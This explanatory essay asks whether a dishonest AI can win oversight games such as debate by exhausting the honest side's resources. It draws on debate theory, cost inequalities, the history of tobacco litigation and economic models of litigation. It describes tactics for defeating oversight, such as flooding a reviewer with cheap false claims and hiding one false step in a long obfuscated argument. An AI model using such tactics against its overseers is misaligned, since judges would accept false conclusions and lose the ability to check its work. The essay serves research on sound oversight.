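# Can a dishonest AI win oversight games by exhausting the honest side's resources?

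## What an oversight game is and how costs can decide it

An oversight game is a procedure with fixed rules in which one or more AI systems argue for answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides. Researchers design such games for work that people cannot check directly, such as a very long proof or a large body of code. In principle, someone could go through every step and ask a competent person about each one. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the best-known oversight game, describes the approach as a way to skip steps in this full check, which would give a safe answer but take too many resources to run.

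The honest side defends the true answer, and the dishonest side defends a false one. Designers want the honest side to win, but arguing takes resources, and refuting a false claim can take more of them than making it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project and submits a paper with its code. Suppose the paper rests on a false statistical assumption. The agent cannot prove the assumption, so it supports it with 200 false claims about earlier studies and the data, each of which takes a second to write. A second AI, whose job is to find flaws, needs ten minutes of computing to refute each claim and has a budget of one day. It can refute 144 claims in that time, which leaves 56 unanswered. A judge who treats unanswered claims as true will accept the false assumption, even though every refutation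 was correct.

### The debate game of 2018

Much of the theory of such games starts from debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
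5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who abandons that line (Alice switching to Hawaii, say) loses. This keeps debates short and means that Bob needs to expose only one flaw in Alice's case, however many arguments she has made.

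To show how far this could extend the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. By the usual rough standard, a computation is feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. If the steps double with every extra digit of input, the computation soon needs more steps than any computer could perform.

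In a theoretical version of the game, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. With one AI that proposes solutions for it to check, it can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two AIs that argue for a polynomial number of turns and play perfectly, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

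Counting primes shows how the opponent helps the judge. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2^100, a 31-digit number. Alice states a total and how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

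This saving depends on heavy computation by Bob. To be sure which half is wrong, he needs the true counts, and with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, counting all the primes in the range takes on the order of 2^50 steps, or about a million billion. Their theorem ignores this work because it gives both debaters unlimited computation. They acknowledged this, calling the complexity results "analogies only". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later challenged the assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, objecting that the 2018 framework requires an honest side that can simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real AI system can do.

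The proposal also depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter and offered one small experiment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. Honesty therefore had an advantage, but both programs searched with the same budget of 10,000 simulated continuations per move, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one side can use more computation than the other.

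Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They propose having a model debate a copy of itself. This equalizes skill, but the copies still have different jobs, and finding an error can take far more work than making one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later theoretical essay by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, treats human judgment as an oracle, meaning a source of answers that anyone can question but not look inside. For instance, the oracle would answer whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw. The essay counts the debating AIs' computation separately from the number of questions the human judge has to answer.

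Designers try to prove that a game is complete and sound. Completeness means the judge accepts a true claim if its defender argues honestly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means the judge rejects a false claim, however cleverly the dishonest side defends it. In debate, both guarantees depend on an honest player making the right moves, and a proof that such moves exist does little to help if that player lacks the resources to find them.

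### Persuasion and exhaustion

The liar in the digit experiment still won about one game in nine. It had to report pixels truthfully but could choose which ones to show, and it was especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. It won these games by persuasion, meaning that the judge heard both sides and chose the wrong one. Human judges have other weaknesses, such as belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater, even one on the right side, can use small biases in its claims to convey information about an unrelated matter without reducing its chance of winning.

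Exhaustion means winning because the other side can no longer pay for the process, whatever the merits. The judge would have ruled correctly on hearing the refutation, but the refutation never comes. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the same game with an unlimited budget for the honest side. If the verdict changes, exhaustion probably decided it. (The test is rough, since a bigger budget also buys better rhetoric.)

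In AI debate, the obvious resource to run out of is computation. The extreme case is the obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano identified in *Debate update*. This is a false argument with many steps, in which neither side can find the wrong step with a reasonable amount of computation.

Money matters most in court, where American cigarette makers beat smokers' lawsuits for decades by outspending the people who brought them. Irving and colleagues suggested that debate designers study when legal argument reaches the truth and when it fails. In *Dave*, Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) list transaction fees, computing and refundable deposits among the costs that can exhaust an honest participant's resources on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

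A debate can also run out of turns. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-move debate about who wins a board game in which the losing player can stall for more than 100 moves. Professional games of Go rarely pass 400 moves, but researchers have constructed games that last more than 10^47. Irving and colleagues propose letting one debater, Alice, claim that the question would take too long to settle, and making her demonstrate it. She stalls while her opponent, Bob, tries to win quickly, and her claim fails if he wins within 100 moves. When this works, a debate that runs out of turns ends in an admission of ignorance, which is much less harmful than a false verdict.

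The last resource is the judge's attention. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that a language model generates in seconds as much code as a careful developer writes in a day, while people read no faster than before. A good game can greatly reduce this reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he disputes. For a computation of a million elementary logic steps, the judge then needs to read about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed step and three to check it. But Alice still has to write down a million values, and Bob has to check them. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't protect Bob from exhaustion.

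### The cost inequality

Suppose that a false claim costs *a* to make and *r* to refute, that the attacker has a budget *A*, and that the defender has a budget *B*. The attacker can make *A*/*a* claims and the defender can refute *B*/*r* of them. If the defender must answer every claim, the attacker wins by exhaustion when

*A*/*a* > *B*/*r*.

If a claim costs $2 to make and $10 to refute, an attacker with $1,000 can make 500 claims. A defender with $4,000, four times the attacker's budget, can refute only 400 of them, leaving 100 unrefuted. Refuting all 500 would take $5,000. A tool that halved the cost of a refutation would also be enough, since $4,000 would then pay for 800.

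The same condition can be written as *A*/*B* > *a*/*r*. The right-hand side is the resource ratio, which is what an attacker must spend for each unit the honest side must spend. Here it is 0.2, so the attacker wins with more than a fifth of the defender's budget. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, a study from the Kleros Cooperative, uses a measure similar to the inverse of this ratio, the harm an attacker does to a victim divided by the harm the attacker accepts.

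When the two budgets are equal, the attacker wins exactly when *r* is greater than *a*. So an equally funded honest side is safe if the central claim of 2018 holds for costs. Whether it does depends heavily on the subject. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of both kinds. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in moments. But proposing that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds, while finding out whether the diet does them any good takes years. The essay also quotes Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but if it held, the honest side would need ten times the attacker's budget.

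The honest side's job can be much easier in mathematics. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) explains that a computer automatically checks a proof written in the language Lean, so a person needs to confirm only that the formal statement means what it should. Padding such a proof with extra steps would not wear anyone out.

Averages can mislead here because the attacker picks the lie, so a defender with enough resources to refute a typical false claim may still run out on the worst one. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the incentives in debate, makes this point about a variant in which a debater gains one point for a convincing refutation and loses two for being refuted. It roughly calculates that honesty is the better strategy only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. For a general guarantee, that must hold even between the easiest lie and the hardest true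 refutation.

The inequality also assumes that every claim needs an answer. Under the 2018 rules, Bob wins by exposing one flaw, so telling many separately refutable lies only gives him more chances to win. A sensible attacker would instead write one long argument with a single false step that looks like all the others. The whole argument then counts as one claim, and *r* becomes the cost of finding the false step. If each of 1,000 steps costs $1 to write and $20 to check, Alice spends $1,000, and Bob spends about $10,000 on average before he finds the error.

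### Four kinds of burden

The honest side's burden is everything it must spend to win, whether computation, money, time or turns. With a fixed *a* and *r*, the burden rises in step with the attacker's spending, but different rules can produce a different relationship. *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense* (King, Pettie and colleagues, 2012) gives a general way to describe this relationship for radio networks, where an attacker spends battery power to drown out a message. Under its requirement, no honest device ever spends more than *f*(*T*) + *c*, where *T* is the attacker's total spending, *f* describes how the burden responds to it, and *c* is the spending needed when nobody attacks. In the paper's own scheme, the expected burden grows as *T* to the power 0.62. Constant factors aside, if an attacker spends a million units, each honest device can expect to spend only about 5,000.

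Four forms of *f* come up repeatedly in courts, debates and blockchain disputes. The table uses invented rates to show what each could mean for an honest side.

| Burden | Attacker spends 1,000 | Attacker spends 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | no limit | no limit |
| Proportional (half the attacker's spending) | 500 | 500,000 |
| Logarithmic (10 for each doubling) | about 100 | about 200 |
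| Fixed by the task | 300 | 300 |

An unbounded burden is the worst kind, because an attacker with few resources can exhaust a defender who has far more. It arises, for example, when an honest participant must fight every challenger at once and the attacker needs almost no resources to add new ones. A burden whose limit grows exponentially with the size of the problem is effectively unbounded too, since no budget can meet it.

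If the defender's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's spending, the outcome depends on the two sides' relative wealth and heavily on the rate. Nehab and colleagues put the rate at 13.4% of the attacker's spending for one blockchain dispute system and 51% for another. In their own design, they aim for a logarithmic burden, where each doubling of the attacker's spending adds the same small amount to the defender's costs.

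If the task alone determines how much work the honest side must do, an attacker can't increase that work by using more resources. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove such a limit for doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem directly, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. A dishonest AI can then exhaust the honest side's resources only if they were too small for the task in the first place.

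## How cigarette makers outspent the people who sued them

American smokers who sued cigarette companies had no such limit on their burden. The first, Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in 1954. Hundreds of people followed over the next four decades, and none of them won in the end, according to Engstrom and Rabin's *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021). Estimates of the number of suits range from about 275 to 813, and only about two dozen reached trial.

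The plaintiffs were right that smoking causes lung cancer, and the companies concealed much of what they knew about it. The suits are therefore a good place to look for an honest side that lost because suing cost too much, though an imperfect one. A smoker also had to show that the company was legally responsible for the illness, and many jurors blamed the smoker.

### Making every case expensive

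The companies resolved to fight each suit through trial and every possible appeal. J.F. Hind set out the policy in a 1977 internal memo: "refuse to settle any case for any amount." The companies accepted spending that could look wasteful in a single suit because it also discouraged other smokers from suing. Lung cancer was killing more than 25,000 Americans a year by the mid-1950s, and Reynolds reasoned in a confidential memo that one loss or settlement would bring thousands of claimants.

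Much of the expense came from discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A smoker who sued already needed experts on pathology, epidemiology and advertising. Company lawyers then questioned the smoker under oath, along with relatives, neighbors and old school friends. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman with lung cancer, answered questions for four days, including one about whether she bit her fingernails. The companies had a legal excuse for prying because a smoker's habits and attitude to risk were relevant to who was to blame.

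According to Engstrom and Rabin, the cigarette companies disclosed very little to the people suing them. They refused to answer even simple questions about their corporate structure. When they had to produce documents, they usually persuaded the judge to issue a protective order, which barred the plaintiff's lawyer from sharing them with lawyers in similar cases. Most of those lawyers worked alone and had little money, and each had to gather the same evidence again. The tenth suit over a product should normally cost less than the first, but the protective orders largely prevented that.

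Two New Jersey cases show the result. In 1983 three law firms agreed to jointly bring a group of suits, eight in all. One was Cipollone's. M. Susan Haines brought another on behalf of the estate of Peter Rossi, who had died of lung cancer in 1982. The firms worked on contingency, meaning they paid all the expenses and would collect only if they won.

By late 1992 the plaintiffs' law firms had spent about $1.2 million on expenses and more than $5 million worth of staff time, according to figures they gave the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey in *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1993). Across the eight cases, the cigarette makers had taken 292 days of depositions and the plaintiffs 107. The firms estimated that each day of questioning required a day and a half of preparation, so the depositions took about 1,000 working days, or four years of work. Jeffrey Harris, one of the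 plaintiffs' experts, answered questions for 22 days. More than eight years after Haines sued, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc., et al* (1992), was still dealing with a pretrial dispute over research documents that the industry wanted to withhold.

A deposition takes up lawyers' time on both sides, so the companies' demands were probably not much cheaper to make than to meet. But the companies had a far bigger budget. In the 1990s the industry's legal fees passed $600 million a year, about a hundred times what the three New Jersey firms had spent in a decade. With that much money, the companies could win by exhaustion even at a resource ratio well above one, where each demand cost them much more than it cost the plaintiffs.

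### Cipollone v. Liggett

Cipollone and her husband sued Liggett and two other cigarette makers in August 1983. She died the next year. Her husband continued the case until he died, after the trial, and their son took over. The two sides filed more than 100 motions (requests for a ruling), and the case went through four appeals before the final judgment and one after it.

The trial lasted four months. In June 1988 the jury awarded $400,000, the first damages any jury had ordered a cigarette company to pay over a smoker's illness. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary in *Cipollone v Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the jury found that Liggett had failed to warn smokers properly before 1966 and had broken promises in its advertising, but it rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. It also found that Rose Cipollone had knowingly taken a risk and bore 80% of the responsibility, so her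 estate got nothing. The $400,000 was for her husband's losses. In 1990 an appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues, which put this money in doubt.

The firms said the case cost them more than $500,000 in expenses and about $2 million in staff time through the trial, then another $150,000 in expenses and $900,000 in staff time in the years after it. The total is at least $3.5 million, almost nine times the award.

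In *Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1993), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division quoted the fee contract from one of the sister cases. Under that contract, the lawyers first took their expenses out of any award, then a third of the next $250,000 and smaller shares of anything above that. If the Cipollones had the same terms, $650,000 of expenses would have used up the whole $400,000 award, leaving the family with nothing and the lawyers with a loss.

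The Supreme Court took up the case to decide whether federal laws requiring warning labels on cigarette packs overrode smokers' claims under state law. In June 1992 it ruled that the 1965 law did not. A stricter 1969 law did block claims that later advertising should have carried better warnings, but claims of fraud, conspiracy and broken promises survived. The ruling mostly helped the family, because the lower federal courts had thrown out more of their claims. Yet on November 4, a few months before the retrial, they dropped the case. Their lawyer, Marc Edell, said it "had become a financial drag". Counsel for Philip Morris, another defendant, said the outcome sent a message about how expensive such cases were to try.

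### The Reynolds memo

Twelve days later Edell's firm, Budd Larner, asked the court to let it drop Haines as well. It offered to give up any claim to the money it had already spent, but the head of a national clearinghouse for tobacco lawyers could find nobody willing to take over. Haines objected that the court should instead restrain the companies, for instance by limiting their depositions and expert witnesses.

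As evidence of the companies' tactics, she cited an April 1988 memo by J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for Reynolds, about some California suits that the plaintiffs had dropped. Jordan attributed this to the company's aggressive use of discovery. Paraphrasing General Patton, he wrote that Reynolds had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

Judge Lechner said this attitude, if the memo reflected it correctly, was "intolerable", and in January 1993 he ordered the firm to stay on the case. He reasoned that a lawyer who takes a case for a share of the winnings accepts the risk of losing money on it. He also doubted that Haines would cost as much as Cipollone, since the earlier suits had produced documents and testimony that the plaintiff could use and had settled some of the legal questions.

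That August the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division gave lawyers more room to leave. Its test for the Smith case compares two sums. Let *D* be the damages that a plaintiff could foreseeably win, *p* the chance of winning them, and *C* the cost of continuing from now until the end of the trial. A firm may withdraw if *pD* is substantially less than *C*. Suppose the likely award is $400,000, the chance of getting it is one in two, and the remaining work will cost $2.5 million. The firm would then be spending $2.5 million for an expected $200,000. (The court didn't apply the test itself. It sent the case back because the firms had given their costs for all eight suits together.)

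A defendant can push a case over this line by raising *C*. But a jury that blames smokers lowers both *p* and *D*, and an unfavorable legal ruling can do the same. A lawyer who says a case has become too expensive may be describing any of these.

### Cost, blame or law

Haines quoted only part of Jordan's memo. In the longer text that SourceWatch reproduces in *R.J. Reynolds Son-of-a-Bitch memo*, Jordan gives two reasons why the California lawyer gave up, and discovery costs come second. The first is a ruling by the state's supreme court that let asbestos victims collect their full damages from any solvent asbestos company, so their lawyers no longer needed a cigarette maker to pay part of the damages. The memo is therefore excellent evidence of Reynolds's strategy but weaker evidence that the strategy worked in those suits, especially since Jordan was writing about his own side's tactics.

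Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, reports that of nearly 150 suits against cigarette makers that ended in the 1950s and 1960s, only 10 or 15 produced a verdict or a judicial ruling for the industry. In most of the others the plaintiffs gave up, discouraged either by rulings in other people's cases or by the companies' legal resources. Levin doesn't say how many gave up for each reason.

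The record is clearer for some suits. Otto Pritchard sued Liggett in 1954 and fought through two trials and several appeals before giving up in the 1960s with a third trial approaching. Cipollone's family quit after the Supreme Court had improved their legal position, so cost is the best explanation, although the jury's 80% finding also mattered because it kept the likely award small. One woman was emotionally exhausted before she ran out of money, and withdrew because she could no longer bear days of questions about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide.

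The companies also usually won the suits that went to trial. Those wins need a different explanation, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had found enough money to get there. Levin cites analysts' estimates that plaintiffs won nearly half of all product liability trials in the same period, so something about cigarette cases hurt the smokers. Rabin (1992), in *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation*, concludes that personal blame became the main issue in the tried cases. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, likewise call blaming the smoker a cornerstone of the defense. The companies told juries both that nobody had proved smoking harmful and that everybody knew the risks. These claims were hard to reconcile, but jurors who believed in personal responsibility often accepted the second.

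Most of this was persuasion, since the juries heard both sides. A richer plaintiff might have changed some of their minds. The Cipollone jury, for example, rejected the conspiracy claim in 1988, five years before insiders began to leak documents about what the companies had hidden. A plaintiff with more money might have found some of those documents sooner.

Unfavorable law mattered most for claims about warnings. New Jersey's supreme court had allowed smokers to bring these claims, so the 1992 ruling weakened the Smith family's case in state court. Smokers probably dropped many suits because of the cost, while most of their losses before a jury came from jurors blaming them for smoking. Nobody has worked out exactly what share of the suits failed for each reason.

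### What changed in the 1990s

The first big change was in the plaintiffs' budget. In March 1994, about sixty leading plaintiffs' firms, many of them rich from asbestos cases, joined to bring *Castano v. American Tobacco* on behalf of some 90 million people addicted to nicotine. Each firm put in $100,000, which gave them a starting fund of $6 million, about as much as the New Jersey firms had spent on eight suits in ten years.

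This pool could match the companies' spending, so the plaintiffs no longer risked running out of money, but the case failed on legal grounds. In 1996 an appeals court ruled that so many people from so many states, each with its own laws, could not sue as one group.

Two months after *Castano* began, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies to recover the public money the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Most other states had followed by the summer of 1997. The states also hired experienced private firms for a share of the winnings, which again gave the plaintiffs' side more to spend. Because one suit covered the medical bills of many smokers, the legal cost per smoker fell steeply. With billions of dollars at stake, even a small chance of winning could justify a large legal bill.

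The states also had an advantage that had little to do with money. Mississippi was suing as a state, so the companies couldn't question the plaintiff about a childhood, as they could with a smoker, or tell a jury that the plaintiff should have known better than to smoke.

Leaked documents lowered the cost of each claim most directly. From 1993, whistleblowers released internal papers on how the companies had manipulated nicotine levels, suppressed information about health risks and aimed advertising at children. Any lawyer could start from this evidence instead of spending years trying to extract it, and the companies could not use protective orders to hide papers that were already public. When judges let the state suits go ahead, discovery produced more documents.

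Liggett, by then a small company, settled first, in March 1997, and agreed to turn over incriminating documents. The four largest companies then settled with the four states closest to trial for about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 they agreed to pay the other 46 states $206 billion, the largest settlement in American history. Engstrom and Rabin list rising legal fees among the reasons the companies settled, along with bad publicity, nervous shareholders and the risk of losing at trial. The 1998 deal covered the states' claims for health care costs, so it did not pay for smokers' own injury suits.

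Those suits later became cheaper for smokers in Florida. In 2006 the state's supreme court threw out a $144.8 billion punitive award in a group case called *Engle*, but it kept some of the jury's findings: that smoking causes certain diseases, that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had wrongfully concealed the dangers. Members of the group could rely on these findings in their own suits without proving them again. Of 258 such cases tried by July 2019, smokers and the companies each won 102, and 54 ended in mistrials. The leaked documents and changed attitudes to the industry must have helped as well, so lower costs don't fully explain why smokers did better than before.

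## Economic models of lawsuits decided by spending

In the cigarette suits, the effect of cost is hard to separate from the effects of blame and unfavorable law. Economists isolate it by reducing a lawsuit to a few numbers: what each step costs, how much money is at stake and how likely each side is to win. The models below assume that both sides know these numbers, care only about money and, as is usual in the United States, pay their own lawyers. The models are crude, but they show how the side with the better case can lose or give up because of cost alone.

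### Nuisance suits

A nuisance suit is a claim that the plaintiff wouldn't take to trial but can still use to get a settlement. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, explain how such a claim can be profitable. The plaintiff files the claim and demands money. The defendant can settle, do nothing and lose by default, or pay for a defense. If the defendant pays for a defense, the plaintiff must either withdraw or pay for a trial.

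Suppose a plaintiff files a $1,000 claim that has only a 1% chance of success at trial. Filing costs the plaintiff $25, a defense costs the defendant $200, and a trial would cost the plaintiff another $100. Both sides know that the plaintiff would back out before trial, because the expected award is only $10. But the defendant can't ignore the claim, because the court would then award the full $1,000. The plaintiff will back out only if the defendant spends $200 on a defense, so the defendant does better to pay a settlement demand of $180, which leaves the plaintiff with a profit of $155.

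Let *f* be the cost of filing, *b* the cost of the defense and *w* the sum claimed. If a trial isn't worth the plaintiff's money, filing still pays whenever

*f* < min(*b*, *w*),

and the plaintiff can get a settlement of up to min(*b*, *w*). The chance of winning doesn't appear in this condition. In the example the resource ratio is 0.125, since the plaintiff spends $25 to threaten the defendant with a cost of $200.

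The result depends heavily on who has to spend first. Sichelman (2008), in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objects that in the model the defendant must pay for a whole defense before the plaintiff pays for anything beyond filing. If a $30 reply were enough to make the plaintiff spend more or quit, the suit would be worth at most $30. Rosenberg and Shavell accept that a defendant can cheaply ask the court to dismiss a claim, but they argue that a skilled plaintiff can draft one that survives. Sichelman also notes that little data exists on how common frivolous suits are.

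A defendant who faces many similar suits can spread the cost of defense across them. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine 1,000 nuisance suits that turn on the same facts. Preparing those facts costs $20,000 once, and each suit needs another $50 of work, so the average defense costs $70 and no plaintiff can get more than that. The defendant may also fight a suit at a loss to build a reputation for toughness. If the loser had to pay the winner's costs, nuisance suits would disappear from the model, because the defense would cost the defendant nothing.

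The model defines a nuisance suit by whether the claim is worth litigating, not whether it is true, so valid claims can qualify too. A plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 won't pay $250 for a trial, but can still settle for up to $200 if a defense would cost that much. Sichelman points out that the definition even covers a plaintiff who is certain to win, if the trial costs more than the award.

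### A defense that costs too much to answer

Defendants can make cheap moves as well. Rosenberg and Shavell mention demands for information during discovery and experts whose statements are hard to refute. They conclude that whichever side can impose large costs on the other should get a better settlement.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning $1,000 and a trial would cost $300, so the claim is worth $600. The defendant has no good defense but demands a large set of documents. The demand costs the defendant $50 to write and would cost the plaintiff $700 to meet, and the court will dismiss the claim if the plaintiff doesn't comply. Continuing would now cost the plaintiff $1,000 for an expected $900, so the plaintiff drops the case. The defendant has spent $50 to avoid an expected loss of $900.

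If *p* is the plaintiff's chance of winning, *a* the cost of the trial and *k* the cost of answering the demand, the plaintiff gives up when

*k* > *pw* − *a*.

The New Jersey court made much the same comparison in its test for letting a law firm leave a cigarette case. A demand can also help the defendant without making the plaintiff drop the case. If answering it cost $400, the plaintiff would go on, but would accept any settlement above $200 instead.

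Plaintiffs can lower *k* by sharing work, just as a defendant can by sharing work across 1,000 nuisance suits. But protective orders can stop plaintiffs from sharing, as they largely did in the cigarette cases.

A plaintiff who drops the $1,000 claim may have plenty of money left, so this isn't quite exhaustion. A bigger budget wouldn't help, because pursuing the claim would still cost more than it was worth. In an oversight game, by contrast, an AI debater whose only goal is to win has no reason to quit over a large computing bill, so only a hard limit on its computation would stop it. The people paying the bill might still decide to quit.

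### Lawsuits that cost money in stages

The parties to a lawsuit pay for it bit by bit over months or years. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, argues that this makes some weak suits credible. In his main example, the expected judgment is 100 and the suit would cost each side 140. If the plaintiff had to pay the 140 all at once, the defendant would not believe the threat to sue and would offer nothing.

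Now suppose the cost is split into two stages of 70, with a chance to settle before each. Once the plaintiff has paid for the first stage, that money can't be recovered, but spending another 70 brings an expected 100, so the threat to continue is credible. At that point the plaintiff would accept anything above 30, and the defendant would pay up to 170, which is the expected judgment plus the remaining legal costs. Bebchuk assumes that one side, picked at random, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so they settle for 100 on average. That is more than the 70 that the first stage costs, so the plaintiff would pay for that stage too. The defendant foresees this and settles at the start, again for 100 on average.

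By the same arithmetic, a suit that cost each side 1,000 would also settle for 100 if the cost were spread over twenty stages of 50. The plaintiff only needs each stage to cost less than the settlement that follows it. In *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk concludes that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, reply that the argument depends on take-it-or-leave-it offers. In real bargaining, a plaintiff who makes a demand has to wait for an answer, and the defendant can make a counteroffer. After the first stage, going to judgment is worth only 30 to the plaintiff, so the defendant can answer every demand with an offer of 30, or 31 to be safe, and the plaintiff gains nothing by refusing. That doesn't cover the 70 the first stage costs the plaintiff, who therefore never starts the suit.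 Schwartz and Wickelgren compare the plaintiff's position to a "never ending treadmill", since each dollar already spent raises the settlement by only a dollar.

They then show that the same tactic works for a weak defense. Take a claim worth 200 and a defense that would cut its value to 100 but cost each side 140. If the cost came all at once, the defendant wouldn't spend 140 to save 100, and the plaintiff could hold out for 200. With two stages of 70, the outcome is completely different:

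1. Once the first stage is over, the defendant will pay another 70 to save 100.
2. The plaintiff now expects a judgment of 100 after paying 70 more, and will settle for 30.
3. The defendant therefore gains by paying for the first stage, because 70 reduces the settlement from 200 to 30.
4. The plaintiff sees at the start that it would take 70 to get 30, and drops the claim.

The defendant pays nothing at all, since the threat is enough. A claim worth 300 would survive, but the plaintiff would settle for 60.

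Weak defenses have this advantage because they reduce what the plaintiff can get by continuing, which is the plaintiff's only bargaining power. Spending money on a weak suit doesn't raise the expected judgment. The argument assumes that delay costs the defendant nothing, which is roughly true of a company that keeps its money until it loses. It also doesn't rule out other ways for a weak suit to succeed. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists several, including cases where one side knows more than the other or where new information may turn up during the suit.

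"Weak" in these examples means that the defense costs more than it saves. Schwartz and Wickelgren decline to say which weak suits and defenses are bad for society. Even so, a defendant can use a weak defense to defeat an honest plaintiff's claim that is worth its cost.

### Spending contests

So far each step has had a fixed price. In a spending contest, each side chooses how much work to do, and more work improves its chances. Katz, in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (1988), models a judge who weighs the two sides' arguments and the merits of the case, with some random error. In a simple version of this model, the honest side wins with probability

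*mx*/(*mx* + *y*),

where *x* is the honest side's effort in hours, *y* is the dishonest side's effort and *m* measures merit. If *m* is 3 and both sides put in the same hours, the honest side wins three times in four. De Mot and Faure (2016), in *Third-Party Financing and Litigation Expenditures*, use an equivalent formula in which merit runs from 0 to 1, and a case with *m* = 3 scores 0.75.

Let *J* be the money at stake, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the price of an hour's work for the honest and the dishonest side. Each side keeps buying hours until the next one would cost more than it adds to the expected result. For the honest side this point comes when

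*Jmy*/(*mx* + *y*)² = *c*₁,

and for the dishonest side when

*Jmx*/(*mx* + *y*)² = *c*₂.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *y*/*x* = *c*₁/*c*₂, or *c*₁*x* = *c*₂*y*. Both sides therefore spend the same amount of money, and the side with the cheaper hours gets more of them. Substituting this into the formula for winning gives the honest side's chance in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own effort:

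*mc*₂/(*mc*₂ + *c*₁).

Suppose the honest side's case is three times stronger (*m* = 3), the stakes are $100,000, and an hour costs the honest side $400 and the dishonest side $100. The honest side wins with probability 3/(3 + 4), or three times in seven. Each side spends about $24,500, which buys the honest side 61 hours and the dishonest side 245. If both sides paid the same hourly price, the honest side would win three times in four. The honest side wins more than half the time only if *m* is greater than *c*₁/*c*₂, which is 4 in this example.

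In this model, the honest side can afford more hours but doesn't buy them, because they would add too little to its chance of winning to justify the expense. If *q* is that chance and *J* is the stakes, each side spends *Jq*(1 − *q*), which is never more than a quarter of the stakes. This limit depends on the stakes, not on how much work it takes to establish the truth.

Katz shows that having more at stake has the same effect as paying less for each hour. If both sides pay the same price but the dishonest side has ten times as much to lose, the honest side's chance of winning falls from 75% to 3/(3 + 10), or 23%. This may explain part of the cigarette makers' advantage over individual smokers, since a company that lost one suit could expect many more.

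Much of the spending in such a contest cancels out. Eastman and Viswanath (2003), in *Repeated Interaction, Deep Pockets, and Litigation Spending*, compare the choice of how much to spend to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do so. Take an evenly balanced case over $100,000 where each side can spend $5,000 or $25,000. If both spend $5,000, each can expect $45,000 after costs. If both spend $25,000, the odds are the same but each can expect only $25,000. If one spends $25,000 and the other $5,000, the bigger spender can expect about $58,000 and the other about $12,000. Each side therefore does better by spending more, whatever the other does.

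Legal scholars disagree about whether the parties can escape this. Eastman and Viswanath describe Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin's argument that repeated dealings within a lawsuit don't help much, because the suit has a known end and a lawyer can't easily tell whether the other side is holding back. John Setear has proposed breaking discovery into smaller requests so that each side can reward the other's restraint. That might work between equals, but a company that wants to deter future plaintiffs has little reason to show restraint.

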